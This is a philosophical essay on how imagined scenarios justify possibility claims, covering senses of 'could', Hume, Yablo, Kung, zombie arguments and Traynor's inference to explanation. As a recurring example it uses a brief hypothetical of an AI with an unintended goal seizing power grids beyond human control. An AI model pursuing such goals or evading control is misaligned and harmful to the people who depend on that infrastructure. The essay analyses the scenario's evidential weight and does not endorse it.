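# Imagined scenarios and the justification of possibility claims

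## What it means to say that something is possible

A possibility claim is a statement that something could happen or could have happened. People often make such claims about things that have never occurred and support them by describing a scenario in which the thing occurs. How much the description supports the claim is a question in the epistemology of modality, the philosophical study of how anyone can know what is possible, impossible or necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, few people object to scenarios that only illustrate a point, but there is dispute about using imagined scenarios to find out about reality.

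Debates about artificial intelligence contain many scenarios of this sort. In one, an AI system has a goal that its makers did not intend. It takes control of infrastructure that people need, such as electricity grids and water supplies, and nobody can stop it. Suppose nothing in this story strikes a reader as absurd, and she comes away convinced that AI could destroy humanity. The word "could" covers several very different things she may have learned. She may have learned that the story contains no contradiction, that no law of nature stands in its way, or that engineers could build such a system within ten years. Or she may have learned only something about herself, namely that she knows of no reason why it could not happen.

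### Five senses of "could"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists everyday sentences with "cannot" that are all true, but for unrelated reasons. Speakers move easily between these senses of possibility. In one of the entry's examples, Caesar says that he could have left the palace, since the doors were unlocked, and Cleopatra answers that he could not have, since he had promised to meet her there. Both are right, because Cleopatra is using a moral sense of "could" and Caesar is not. Five senses other than the moral one matter for claims about what may happen.

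Something is *logically* possible if its description contains no contradiction. A married bachelor is logically impossible, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. This is a weak requirement, since even a bachelor who jumps over the moon meets it.

*Metaphysical* possibility also depends on what the things in question are. Your parents could have failed to meet, but many philosophers hold that you could not have been born to different parents, because their child would have been someone else. The philosopher Saul Kripke made such cases famous. On his view, gold must have atomic number 79, and a substance with atomic number 78 would not be gold, however much it looked like gold. Chemists had to discover that gold has atomic number 79, so someone who had never studied chemistry could describe gold with atomic number 78 without contradicting herself, even though on Kripke's view such gold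 could not exist.

Something is *physically* possible if the laws of nature allow it. Traveling faster than light, for example, is physically impossible. Many philosophers think that the laws could have been different, so that faster-than-light travel is still metaphysically possible. Others, called necessitarians, hold that the laws could not have been different, so that physical and metaphysical possibility coincide.

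*Practical* possibility concerns what could come about from present conditions, using means that exist or that somebody can build. A traveller in London cannot reach New York within an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. The laws of physics allow the trip, and it may be practically possible in thirty years. A practical possibility claim therefore needs a date, which people often leave out.

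Finally, something is *epistemically* possible if it may be true for all we know. Once the evidence clears Fred, a detective says that he cannot be the killer. For a newspaper reader who has not seen the evidence, Fred may still be the killer. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains, the limits here have to do with knowledge, justification or rationality. In the other senses, logic or the world sets the limits.

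The sentence "AI could destroy humanity" changes its meaning with each sense, and so does the kind of finding that would refute it.

| Sense of "could" | What "AI could destroy humanity" means | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical | The description of AI destroying humanity contains no contradiction | A contradiction in the description |
| Metaphysical | What AI systems and human beings are leaves room for it | A fact about the nature of either that excludes it |
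| Physical | No law of nature rules it out | A law that rules it out |
| Practical | Some route leads to it from present conditions, with means that exist or that somebody can build | An obstacle on every route that nobody could remove in the period concerned |
| Epistemic | For all anyone knows, AI will destroy humanity | Knowledge that it will not |

The logical claim is close to trivial. An engineer or a government would most want the practical claim settled, which is much harder to support.

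### Why support for a weak claim does not carry over to a strong one

On the standard model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007), logical possibilities form the widest set. Metaphysical possibilities are a subset of these, and physical possibilities are a subset of the metaphysical ones. Practical possibilities form a still smaller set. The sets nest because each narrower sense of "possible" adds a condition, which can only rule events out. A physically possible event must be consistent with logic, the natures of things and the laws of nature. A practically possible event must also be consistent with present conditions and available means.

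An event that is compatible with a set of facts *S* and some further facts *T* together is therefore compatible with *S* alone, but an event that is compatible with *S* alone may or may not be compatible with both. A traveller who learns that physics permits a one-hour crossing of the Atlantic has not learned that there is a flight. Similarly, a reader who has checked that the AI scenario is coherent has evidence that it is logically possible, but to judge whether it is practically possible, she still needs to know how AI systems come to have goals and what the operators of a grid can switch off. In a newer survey of the field, Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner list this as a separate problem, the "navigation question" of how people get from one kind of possibility to another, alongside the "access question" of how people come to know about any possibility at all.

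Epistemic possibility does not nest with the other kinds of possibility, as Goldbach's conjecture shows. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5). Nobody has proved or refuted it, according to a 2019 article by Explaining Science, updated in November 2026. The computing project *Goldbach conjecture verification* had checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10^18 by April 2012. So for all anyone knows, the conjecture may be true or false.

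On the usual view, mathematical truths could not have been otherwise. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, an even number that violates it is as impossible as a married bachelor. If the conjecture is false, some particular even number violates it and would have done so however the universe had turned out, so the conjecture could not have been true. Its truth and its falsity are both epistemically possible, because nobody yet knows which is the case, but one of them is impossible outright.

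Some philosophers use a stricter notion, also set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which a claim is open for a person only if ideal reasoning, free of human limits, could not rule it out from her evidence. An ideal reasoner might already have settled Goldbach's conjecture, so on this notion one of the answers may already be ruled out. The everyday phrase "for all we know" concerns the reasoning people have actually done.

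Learning something can rule out epistemic possibilities. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of the primes, in November 2026, and that specialists in proof-checking software certified the proof the next day. If the proof stands, the hypothesis could never have been false, although for 167 years mathematicians had to allow that it might be.

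Something can also be epistemically impossible for a person even though it could have been true. Someone who sees a cup on the left side of a table knows that it is not on the right, so its being on the right is no longer an epistemic possibility for her, although the cup could have been there.

Oddly, then, ignorance is enough to make "AI could destroy humanity" true on the epistemic reading. A person who knows nothing about AI can correctly say that, for all she knows, it will destroy humanity. Her remark can still matter, because decisions often depend on epistemic possibilities. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella wants to know whether it may be raining now, and gains little from hearing that rain is physically possible. But a listener who hears the remark about AI learns about the limits of the speaker's knowledge and nothing about power grids.

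### Why a possibility claim states no probability

In the usual formal treatment, a claim is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. The definition gives the worlds no weights, so it is possible in exactly the same sense that the next toss of a coin will land heads and that a given lottery ticket will win the jackpot.

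Something can be possible and still have a probability of zero. If a dart can land anywhere on a board, and no point is more likely than another, standard probability theory gives each exact point a probability of zero, yet the dart lands on one of them. So a reader who is convinced by the AI scenario that catastrophe is possible, in whichever sense, cannot infer even a rough probability from that, such as "more than one in a million". In the epistemic sense, she may feel that she ought to give some weight to whatever she cannot rule out, but how much depends on evidence that the possibility claim does not contain.

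### Imagining, conceiving and supposing

People who say they "can imagine" an AI catastrophe may be reporting any of several mental acts, some of which could be stronger evidence than others that such a catastrophe is possible.

To imagine something is to represent it without taking it to be how things actually are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) uses the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen's distinction between imagining in mental images (pictures, sounds and the like) and imagining as an attitude, in which a person treats a claim as fiction. The two often occur together, but Van Leeuwen argues that they can occur separately. In his example, a reader of *The Lord of the Rings* imagines that elves can live forever, which she could not do by running a mental film of it because that would take too long.

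To suppose something is to adopt it for the sake of argument and see what follows. People can easily suppose something impossible. For example, a standard proof that there is no largest prime begins by supposing that there is one. So the fact that someone can suppose something is no evidence that it is possible.

To conceive of something, in the sense that matters for possibility claims, is to think of a situation in which it is true and to find that situation coherent. A geometer can easily conceive of a figure with a thousand sides, although nobody can picture one distinctly. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, quoted in *Beyond the limits of imagination* (Traynor, 2021), compares conceiving to perceiving. Just as something we perceive appears to us to be true, something we find conceivable appears to us to be possible.

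Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between imagining and supposing. Magdalena Balcerak Jackson holds that imagining involves simulating a perspective or an experience, while supposing involves only accepting a proposition and reasoning from it. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft count supposing as one kind of imagining. For judging scenarios, the exact line matters less than the fact that one scenario usually calls for more than one of these acts. A reader of the AI scenario can picture dark streets and engineers typing at dead terminals, but she cannot picture the system's unintended goal, or that nobody *can* stop the system rather than that nobody does. She supposes these things because the author tells her to. They are stipulations, parts of a scenario that are true in it only because its author says so.

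### Warrant and inference to the best explanation

Warrant, or justification, is support that makes it reasonable to hold a belief. (Some philosophers reserve "warrant" for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, which is a higher standard.) Warrant comes in degrees and falls short of proof, so a person can have it for a belief that turns out to be false.

The simplest justification for a possibility claim is an actual case, since whatever happens is possible. Someone who sees a cup on the left of a table knows that it can be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several proposed explanations of how she also knows that it could have been on the right. She may imagine the cup moving across and find no contradiction, work it out from what cups and tables are, or remember similar objects that people have moved. Nobody needs to choose between these methods for a cup, because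 they all give the same answer. For an event unlike anything so far, imagining may be the only method available, and then it matters a good deal whether that method is sound.

Inference to the best explanation, or abduction, is a common way of gaining warrant without proof. It means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the facts better than its rivals would. The philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of someone who sees peculiarly shaped tracks in the snow and concludes that a person on snowshoes has recently passed. Lipton admits that a trained monkey on snowshoes might have left the tracks, or that an artist might have etched them. John Norton quotes both the example and these rival explanations in *The Material Theory of Induction*.

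The walker starts with a fact, the tracks, and thinks of hypotheses that would explain it if they were true. She compares them for simplicity, for what they tell her about the mechanism, and for fit with what she already knows, such as how rarely anyone trains monkeys to wear snowshoes. She should then accept the best one, unless all of them are poor. Lipton (2000) includes this condition in his fuller statement of the method in *Inference to the Best Explanation*: "when the best one is sufficiently good".

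Her conclusion does not follow logically from the tracks, and more information could overturn it. Bas van Fraassen raised a deeper worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) discusses at length. The walker compares only the hypotheses that have occurred to her, so if the true one is not among them, she will pick the best of a bad lot. The "best" explanation could also mean different things. Lipton separates the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct, and proposes that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. This guide can fail, since saying that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive power" is very likely correct but explains almost nothing, while a conspiracy theory can account for every detail and be false.

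Norton complains that examples like the snow tracks make the method look too easy, because nobody takes the rival explanation, the monkey, seriously. Scientists often face serious rival theories. J. J. Thomson's theory that cathode rays are particles, for example, had to overcome Philipp Lenard's theory that they are waves in the ether. On Norton's reading of the history, in many such cases a theory won mainly because its competitors slowly failed. If he is right, much of an explanation's warrant comes from eliminating its rivals, and an explanation that has faced only weak rivals has little warrant.

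Lipton's walker sees real tracks, but a scenario supplies only imagined ones, and nobody would infer from a story about snow that someone has just walked past the house. Opinions differ on whether a scenario shows anything about what *could* be the case. On one view, imagining something is evidence that it is possible, much as seeing something is evidence that it is there. Traynor goes further and argues that the best explanation of an imagined event is itself possible, even if nobody can imagine the explanation directly. Peter van Inwagen holds that people judge everyday possibilities well enough, but that imagination cannot support claims about matters far from experience. A fourth view is that people should sort imagined outcomes by what they know about them before deciding how seriously to take each one.

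## The view that imagining something is evidence that it is possible

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume cited as an established maxim of metaphysics that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". He argued, for example, that people can form the idea of a golden mountain, so such a mountain could exist. Nobody can form the idea of a mountain without a valley, so people regard that as impossible. Hume thought that ideas are copies of what people have sensed or felt, so for him forming the idea of a golden mountain was close to picturing one.

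Many ordinary beliefs about possibility seem to come from imagining. In *Imagining Possibilities*, Gregory (2004) reports that he believes there might have been butterflies with golden wings because he tried to imagine some and succeeded. Philosophers take the same step when they test definitions. If someone defines knowledge as true belief, a critic can describe a gambler who is convinced for no reason that his horse will win, and is right. The gambler has a true belief but doesn't know that his horse will win. The definition fails if there could be such a gambler, even if none exists, and most people accept that there could be as soon as they hear the story. Anyone who denies that imagining is evidence of possibility has to explain what else persuades people.

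However, Hume's maxim has exceptions. Gregory mentions the children's story in which the sun and the wind compete to get a man's coat off. Children easily imagine this contest, though it is impossible. Ancient stargazers could imagine that Hesperus, the evening star, would outlast Phosphorus, the morning star. This is also impossible, because both are the planet Venus and nothing can outlast itself.

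### Yablo's criterion

In *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), Stephen Yablo proposed a weaker principle, that a person is justified in thinking that something is possible if she can imagine a world that she takes to verify it. She may still be wrong, just as she may be wrong about what she sees. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a modified form of this principle.

She has to imagine a situation, and entertaining a sentence is not enough. The situation can be sketchy. In Yablo's example, someone who imagines a tiger imagines it as having some definite pattern of stripes, although there is no particular pattern that she imagines it as having. (Peter van Inwagen objects that for far-fetched claims nobody can supply enough of the relevant detail.)

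The imaginer also has to take the situation to *verify* the claim, so that if things were as she imagines them, the claim would be true. For example, imagining a computer printing out a long even number while mathematicians announce that it is not the sum of two primes does not verify that Goldbach's conjecture is false, because computers and mathematicians make mistakes. She would have to add that the number really is a counterexample, and adding this gives her no sense that there could be one. Yablo reports that no thought experiment he can perform makes the conjecture appear to him either possible or impossible. He counts it as undecided, which seems right.

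Yablo also explains why people find impossible things conceivable. Typically they are unaware of a fact that rules the thing out, or of what follows from that fact. The ancients could imagine Hesperus without Phosphorus because they did not know that the two were identical. So someone who doubts that golden-winged butterflies are possible should point to a fact the imaginer has missed, perhaps about wing scales, rather than just say that imagination sometimes goes wrong.

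### Imagination compared with perception

The criterion rests on a comparison between imagination and perception that many philosophers find attractive. Kind, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Imagination in the Western Tradition*, notes that belief aims at what is true, and that imagination might similarly be taken to aim at what is *possibly* true. Imagination would then give people access to the possible much as perception gives them access to the actual. The comparison helps the view because nobody demands that perception be infallible. A straight stick looks bent in water, yet people reasonably trust their eyesight until they have a reason to doubt it.

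Psychologists have found similarities between picturing something and seeing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* describes an experiment that Perky published in 1910. She asked people to picture a banana on a screen and then, without telling them, projected a faint image of one, which she slowly brightened. Eventually, people entering the room could see the image, but her subjects still believed they were only imagining it. Brain scans later showed that some areas active in recognising objects are also active in picturing them. Brain damage makes some patients ignore half of what is in front of them, and some of these patients also ignore the same half of what they picture.

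These findings concern the mechanisms that produce images and leave open whether those mechanisms are good at detecting possibilities. On that question, the comparison with perception is weak. When someone sees a cup, the cup helps cause her experience, and the experience stops if somebody removes the cup. A merely possible golden mountain causes nothing, including the experience of imagining it. Kind adds that people have more control over what they imagine than over what they see. She cannot see a gorilla just by deciding to, but she can usually imagine one that way. This control is incomplete, since tunes and scenes from horror films return against people's wishes, but mere possibilities do not cause these unwanted images either.

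A person who perceives something can look again to check a detail, such as how many stripes a tiger in the zoo has. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett used an imagined tiger to argue that mental images are unlike pictures, because people who picture a tiger usually cannot say how many stripes it has. Philosophers dispute what this proves about images. The problem for possibility claims is that someone who looks again at an imagined tiger and counts its stripes may have put them there herself.

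A defender of the view can use the comparison to answer the objection that imagination is sometimes wrong, but the comparison gives no positive reason to trust imagination. To give one, the defender has to find something in an imagining that the imaginer did not simply put there.

### Kung's two kinds of content

In his doctoral dissertation, *Imagination and Modal Epistemology* (2002), the philosopher Peter Kung argued that if conceiving is to be evidence of possibility, "conceive" cannot mean think, understand, suppose or find believable. He proposed sensory imagination, the kind that involves mental images, as the best candidate. In *Imagining as a Guide to Possibility* (2010), he developed the proposal by dividing what a person imagines into two parts.

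An example from Gregory, who uses it for another purpose, illustrates Kung's distinction between two kinds of imagined content. If you picture yourself under the hooves of a cow, your mental image contains shapes and colours, such as a large brown-and-white body above a smaller one. But you imagine that a cow is trampling you, not just that something resembling a cow is trampling something resembling you. Kung calls the shapes and colours, with their arrangement in space, *qualitative* content. Everything else is *assigned* content, which consists of labels on things in the image ("that one is me") and stipulations about the scene, for example that it is a Tuesday or that the cow escaped from a nearby farm.

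The division explains how people can imagine impossible things. Someone who imagines Hesperus outlasting Phosphorus may picture two bright points, one of which fades while the other shines on. The picture itself shows something possible, because one light can outlast another. The scene becomes impossible only when she labels the lights "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", and nothing in the image rules out those labels.

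According to the summary *Kung's Modal Epistemology*, a person can imagine anything by assignment except what she can rule out for certain as necessarily false. To use Gregory's example, she cannot imagine that Bob is both dead and not dead, because she sees at once that he could not be. But she can picture a woman at a blackboard covered in symbols and stipulate that the woman has correctly proved Goldbach's conjecture. She can then keep the same picture and stipulate that the woman has correctly refuted it. Both imaginings succeed, although at least one is of something impossible.

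Her success therefore shows only that she is not certain either way, and she would lack that certainty whether or not the thing was possible. If such success were evidence, ignorant people would have more evidence than well-informed ones. A person who has never studied chemistry can label a yellow lump "gold with atomic number 78" without strain. A chemist who accepts Kripke's view of gold cannot, and it would be absurd to say that the chemist has lost evidence by learning more.

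A case that Christopher Peacocke described in 1985 separates the mental image from what is stipulated about it. Someone can imagine a suitcase, or imagine a suitcase with a cat completely hidden behind it. The same image will do for both, and the two imaginings differ only in the stipulation that a cat is there. So the image cannot be what shows that a cat could be behind a suitcase, since it is the same when no cat is imagined.

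Kung has to explain how people know that a cat could be behind a suitcase, and he can do so in two ways. A person who has pictured only the suitcase and stipulated the cat can imagine walking round the suitcase and seeing a furry, cat-sized shape behind it, so that she now pictures what she had stipulated. (The label "cat" is still an assignment, but a harmless one, since she knows that there are cats and what they look like.) Or she can rely on her knowledge that real cats are often smaller than real suitcases. Neither method works for a lump of gold with atomic number 78, although the image of the suitcase is the same and the stipulation is just as easy to make. If she imagines walking round the suitcase, she will picture a yellow lump, which could be anything yellow, and she knows of no gold with that atomic number.

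Kung's test generalises from such cases. According to *Kung's Modal Epistemology*, imagining something justifies the claim that it is metaphysically possible if two conditions are met. First, the qualitative content of the imagining must depict a situation in which, intuitively, the thing is the case. Second, the imaginer must be able to authenticate every assignment, either from what she knows about the actual world or from what she could picture without help from other unauthenticated assignments.

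On this account, images count as evidence because picturing a scene shows a consistent way of filling three-dimensional space. This may overstate what picturing a scene shows. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of three solid bars that seem to meet at right angles. Each corner looks fine by itself, but no straight-edged solid could have all three corners joined as they appear. If someone can stare at a drawing and miss such a conflict, they can presumably miss one in a mental image, which is usually vaguer. Kung can answer that qualitative content, like eyesight, is only fallible evidence. That answer seems fair for simple objects such as suitcases, but less reassuring for complicated machinery.

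### When people disagree about what they can imagine

Philosophers have been stuck for decades in a disagreement about what is imaginable. They cannot settle it by going to look, as two people could if they disagreed about whether there is a cat in a field.

In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a human being that has no conscious experience. It winces and swears when it stubs its toe, but it feels nothing. David Chalmers made zombies famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where he used them to argue against physicalism, the view that everything about people, including their consciousness, is physical. Chalmers argues that zombies are conceivable and that what is conceivable is possible. He concludes that physicalism is false, because if a being physically just like you could feel nothing, then your physical make-up does not by itself guarantee that you feel anything.

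Keith Frankish replied in 2007 with the *anti-zombie*, which is also an exact physical duplicate of a human being, but is conscious and has no non-physical properties. Frankish finds anti-zombies conceivable. If what is conceivable is possible, there could be a being whose consciousness came entirely from the physical properties it shares with a human. Those properties would then be enough for consciousness wherever they occurred, so a zombie, which also has them, would have to be conscious. Zombies and anti-zombies therefore cannot both be possible, yet many people find both conceivable.

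Each side can answer the other by denying that its opponents imagine what they say they imagine. A physicalist may say that people who report imagining zombies are only supposing that zombies exist, and a critic of physicalism may say the same about anti-zombies. Neither can observe what the other is imagining. Chalmers relies on what ideal reasoning could not rule out, rather than on anyone's feeling of having imagined something, but the two sides also disagree about what an ideal reasoner would rule out.

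Gregory proposes a stricter test that might seem to help. He calls a claim "unshakeably imaginable" if a person can imagine it and could still do so while bearing in mind any true supposition about how things actually are. He leaves out suppositions about possibility and truths that nobody could have discovered. In his example, Janet, a colleague of Clark Kent, can imagine Superman outliving Clark. Once she supposes that Clark *is* Superman, she no longer can, because she would have to imagine him outliving himself. The test works well here because everyone who has read the comics agrees that Clark is Superman.

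The two sides of the zombie debate disagree about whether consciousness is physical. If consciousness is actually a physical process, then imagining a zombie is like imagining Superman outliving Clark, and a person who bears this in mind should no longer be able to do it. If consciousness is actually non-physical, the same problem arises for anti-zombies instead. To know which supposition to make, one would already have to know whether physicalism is true. Gregory himself says that his conclusions cannot support one important class of philosophical arguments from imaginability to possibility.

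By Kung's distinction, neither side seems to have much evidence from imagination. A person who pictures a zombie stubbing its toe has the same image as someone who pictures an ordinary human doing so. The zombie's lack of feeling is stipulated, like the cat behind the suitcase, and imagining the zombie from another angle would not reveal it. The anti-zombie's lack of non-physical properties is also stipulated. A defender of zombies could fairly object that a lack of consciousness would never show up in an image, so a test based on images could not have supported her. But this objection does not give her evidence from imagination. Rebecca Hanrahan would settle such disputes by comparing explanations of the imagined event.

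### How people know everyday possibilities

Most possibilities that people deal with are more ordinary than zombies. In *Core Imagination*, Boardman and Schoonen (2025) ask how people without special training know about these ordinary possibilities, and they look for the answer in developmental psychology.

One worry about this view is that people control what they imagine. Suppose you decide beforehand that people in your imagined scenarios will not walk through walls. You then notice that you never imagine anyone doing so, and you conclude that people cannot walk through walls. You have learned nothing, because your conclusion only reflects what you decided at the start. Peter Langland-Hassan compares this to trying to get richer by handing yourself a dollar. Imagination can teach people about what is possible only if it works under limits that they did not choose.

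Boardman and Schoonen find such limits in "core cognition", a set of mental systems that many psychologists think people have from their earliest months. One of these systems deals with physical objects, and it leads people to expect that objects will not pass through one another or jump from place to place.

In a 1986 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, infants of six and eight months watched a car roll down a ramp and pass behind a screen. For some, a block stood behind the track, and for others it stood on the track, so that the car seemed to have gone through it. The second event surprised them, as it should have if they expected objects to be solid. Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues tested the other expectation in 1995. They showed infants an object going behind one screen and an identical-looking one coming out from behind another, without anything crossing the gap between them. Afterwards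 the infants reacted more strongly to a display with one object than to a display with two. Apparently they had taken the first scene to contain two objects, since a single object would have had to jump the gap.

Boardman and Schoonen suggest that imagination re-runs these systems "offline", without input from the eyes, and so has the same limits. In their example, someone who has locked her keys in her car and has a plane to catch imagines taking a taxi, a train or a bicycle to the airport. She doesn't have to rule out the keys jumping into her pocket or her hand passing through the car door, because these solutions never occur to her. Boardman and Schoonen also cite studies in which children and adults judge it impossible for objects to break these rules.

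The infant experiments test what infants expect when they watch real objects. They do not test whether imagination obeys the same limits. Boardman and Schoonen support that hypothesis mainly with the theory that imagination simulates other mental processes and with examples like the locked car. The hypothesis fits what most people notice about their own planning, but it covers only a small part of what people want to know. Boardman and Schoonen acknowledge that the limits do not exclude everything that is impossible in daily life. Beliefs about the circumstances have to exclude much of the rest. For example, the traveller cannot work out that the trains are on strike from her sense of how solid things move.

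The account also concerns possibility in an everyday sense, which depends on people's circumstances and interests. It does not imply that keys jumping into a pocket is impossible in the widest, metaphysical sense. Core cognition of objects does not cover atomic numbers or computer programs, so in those areas an imaginer can again put whatever she likes into the scenario.

### Scenarios told in words

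Someone who reads a scenario understands its sentences, supposes that they are true for the length of the story, and perhaps finds them believable. In 2002, Kung rejected these mental acts as evidence that something is possible. The reader may also form images, but the scenario usually includes claims that no image could show.

A reader of the AI scenario can picture dark streets and dead terminals. These images are good evidence that a city could lose power, which nobody doubted, but they would fit a story about a storm or a strike equally well. The claim that an AI system caused the blackout is an assignment, as are the system's unintended goal and the claim that nobody can stop it. For that last claim, a reader can at most picture people trying and failing, and those people might have succeeded with another method.

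On Kung's test, the scenario supports the possibility claim only if the reader can authenticate these assignments. Imagining more detail will not help her much, since she cannot picture an unintended goal from different sides any more than she can a zombie's lack of feeling. She must instead rely on knowledge of the actual world. She may know that computers control parts of real power grids, which would authenticate one piece of the story. The goal and the failure of every attempt to stop the system need the same kind of support. If she has none, her imagining gives her no evidence either way, because failing to authenticate a stipulation is not evidence that it is impossible.

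Some possibility claims can be justified without imagining anything, so the test is not as strict as it may look. Much of what people rightly think possible is hard to picture. No mental image shows that prices could rise by ten per cent in a year, for example, but people know that prices have risen that fast before, and this would justify the claim even for someone who had never imagined it.

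## The view that the best explanation of an imagined event is itself possible

Unlike the claim about rising prices, some possibility claims have neither a precedent nor a mental image to support them. For example, nobody has observed time passing while nothing changes, and nobody can picture observing it, because noticing that time is passing is itself a change in the observer's mind. Philosophers who disagree about whether such an interval is possible therefore cannot settle the matter by trying to picture one.

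Traynor proposes reasoning about imagined events as scientists reason about observed ones, by inferring what best explains them. Thomson could not see the particles in his cathode rays, but he inferred that they existed because they explained what he could see. Similarly, two people who agree that an imagined event could happen can ask what would best explain it and conclude that the explanation is possible too, even if neither can imagine that explanation. Traynor intends this method for disputes in which both sides trust imagination in general but have a reason to think it cannot settle the case at hand. He does not try to persuade anyone who distrusts imagination altogether.

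John Locke once changed his mind in roughly this way. He had held that bodies act on each other only by pushing. After reading Newton on gravity, he still could not conceive of any other way. But he wrote to Edward Stillingfleet that he had been wrong to limit God's power by his own narrow conceptions, and he promised to correct his book. Locke based his new belief about what is possible on a belief about what actually happens, whereas Traynor wants to draw such conclusions from imaginary events.

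### Newton's spheres, Shoemaker's freezes and Turing's test

Isaac Newton described a universe that contains only two spheres joined by a cord. The spheres neither attract nor repel each other and stay the same distance apart, yet the cord is taut. Newton's explanation was that the spheres are rotating, as two weights on a string pull it tight when someone whirls them round. They must rotate relative to something, but neither sphere moves relative to the other, and the universe contains nothing else. Newton concluded that they rotate relative to absolute space, space that exists independently of the things in it.

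Newton also concluded that absolute space actually exists. Traynor thinks this needs a further argument, because the inference relied on the imagined universe being empty, and ours is not. He concludes only that space *could* be absolute. Even this may be a lot for an opponent to accept. If she believes that space has its nature necessarily, then a single possible world with absolute space would mean that space is absolute in our world too.

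In *Time Without Change* (1969), the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker imagined a universe with three inhabited regions. Everything in region A freezes for a year every third year, everything in region B every fourth year, and everything in region C every fifth. People in a frozen region notice nothing, but their neighbours can watch them and tell them afterwards how long the freeze lasted. In year 12, for example, A and B freeze together while people in C watch. Since 60 is the smallest number divisible by 3, 4 and 5, all three regions should first freeze together in year 60, when nobody will be able to watch.

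If that happens, year 61 will seem to everyone to follow year 59 directly. The inhabitants will then find that the gaps between freezes have doubled.

| Region | Freezes | Usual number of unfrozen years between freezes | Number the inhabitants count around year 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Every third year | 2 | 4 |
| B | Every fourth year | 3 | 6 |
| C | Every fifth year | 4 | 8 |

They can explain this in two ways. Perhaps all three regions froze for a year, so that nothing changed anywhere and the three patterns held. Or perhaps there was no such year, and all three regions skipped a freeze at the same time, as they will again after another 59 years. The total freeze is the simpler explanation because it keeps three simple rules without exceptions.

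According to IAI's *Time may pass even in a universe that doesn't change*, Shoemaker argued that there could be evidence of time passing without change, but did not argue directly that time could pass this way. Traynor tries to justify the step from the possibility of evidence for something to the possibility of the thing itself. Other philosophers have borrowed this pattern of argument. Conlon's *A Spatial Analogue to Shoemaker's Global Freeze Argument* (2016) describes a world whose inhabitants could observe good evidence that the whole universe had shifted, with every object moving the same distance in the same direction. Such a shift would not change the objects' positions relative to one another, so it would be motion relative to space itself, as in Newton's case.

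Alan Turing's example is a game he proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden human and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. On Traynor's reading, thought would be the best explanation of such a performance, so machines could think. People can stage this event, unlike the other two. Once a machine passes, the question becomes how to explain a performance that people have observed rather than imagined.

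In all three cases, people can imagine the event but not, or not obviously, its explanation. They can picture a taut cord, a motionless region or a typed conversation, but no picture would show absolute space, a year without change or a machine's thoughts.

### Explanations that may turn out to be impossible

Anyone who infers the best explanation needs a list of candidates. Lipton called these potential explanations, and he counted something as a potential explanation of our observations if it explains them in some possible world where we make those observations. This definition causes no problem for tracks in the snow, since nobody doubts that there could be a person on snowshoes. But someone who wants to show that machines could think cannot put "the machine is thinking" on her list unless some possible world contains a thinking machine, so she would have to assume her conclusion.

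Traynor therefore reads "potential" epistemically. A hypothesis belongs on the list if its truth would explain the event, even if it later turns out that it could not have been true. For instance, the hypothesis that Batman and Bruce Wayne are two men would explain why their voices differ. They are the same man, so they could not have been two, but someone who doesn't know this has good reason to consider the hypothesis.

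Biggs (2010), in *Abduction and Modality*, gives an example in which most of the candidate explanations must be impossible. Water and H2O always occur together. One explanation is that they are the same thing. Another is that they are different things, but there could not be H2O without water. A third is that only the laws of nature connect them, so that under other laws there could have been H2O without water. If one of these explanations is right, the other two are impossible. Lipton's definition would exclude those two before anyone had compared the three.

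The epistemic reading removes the circularity, but it allows impossible hypotheses on the list of candidate explanations. Being on the list is therefore no evidence that a hypothesis is possible, and all the support for its possibility has to come from its being the best explanation.

### From imagined evidence to a principle

Traynor looks for a general principle behind the three cases. He starts from a notion of conceiving that Yablo takes from Hilary Putnam, on which people conceive of something by imagining evidence that would justify believing it. This suggests that if a person can imagine a scenario in which she is rationally persuaded of *p*, then *p* is possible.

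The view that the best explanation of an imagined event is itself possible cannot be right, because people can imagine being rationally persuaded of almost anything. Someone can imagine chemists reporting that water is not H2O but some other compound, XYZ. She can also imagine every mathematician in the world announcing a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, or a refutation of it. It would be reasonable to believe the mathematicians in either case, so the view implies that both the truth and the falsity of the conjecture are possible.

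Traynor repairs the view in several ways. The starting point must be a world that both sides accept as possible, not just a scenario that one of them can imagine. The evidence must consist of observable facts about that world, which accommodates Kung's point that stipulations are not evidence. Stipulations may still fill in undisputed details, but *p* itself must not be stipulated. And the conclusion must be "objectively reasonable", which for Traynor means that it takes account of all relevant facts and is not just the best of several poor explanations. On this second version, if the observable facts of some possible world make it objectively reasonable to conclude that *p* is true there, then we should conclude that *p* is possible.

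The phrase "we should conclude" now causes a problem. The principle would oblige people to draw conclusions from all the countless possible worlds that nobody has ever thought about. If we restrict it to worlds that we have considered and judged possible, it becomes trivial. Anyone who already thinks that *w* is possible, and that she should conclude that *p* is true at *w*, hardly needs the principle to conclude that *p* is possible.

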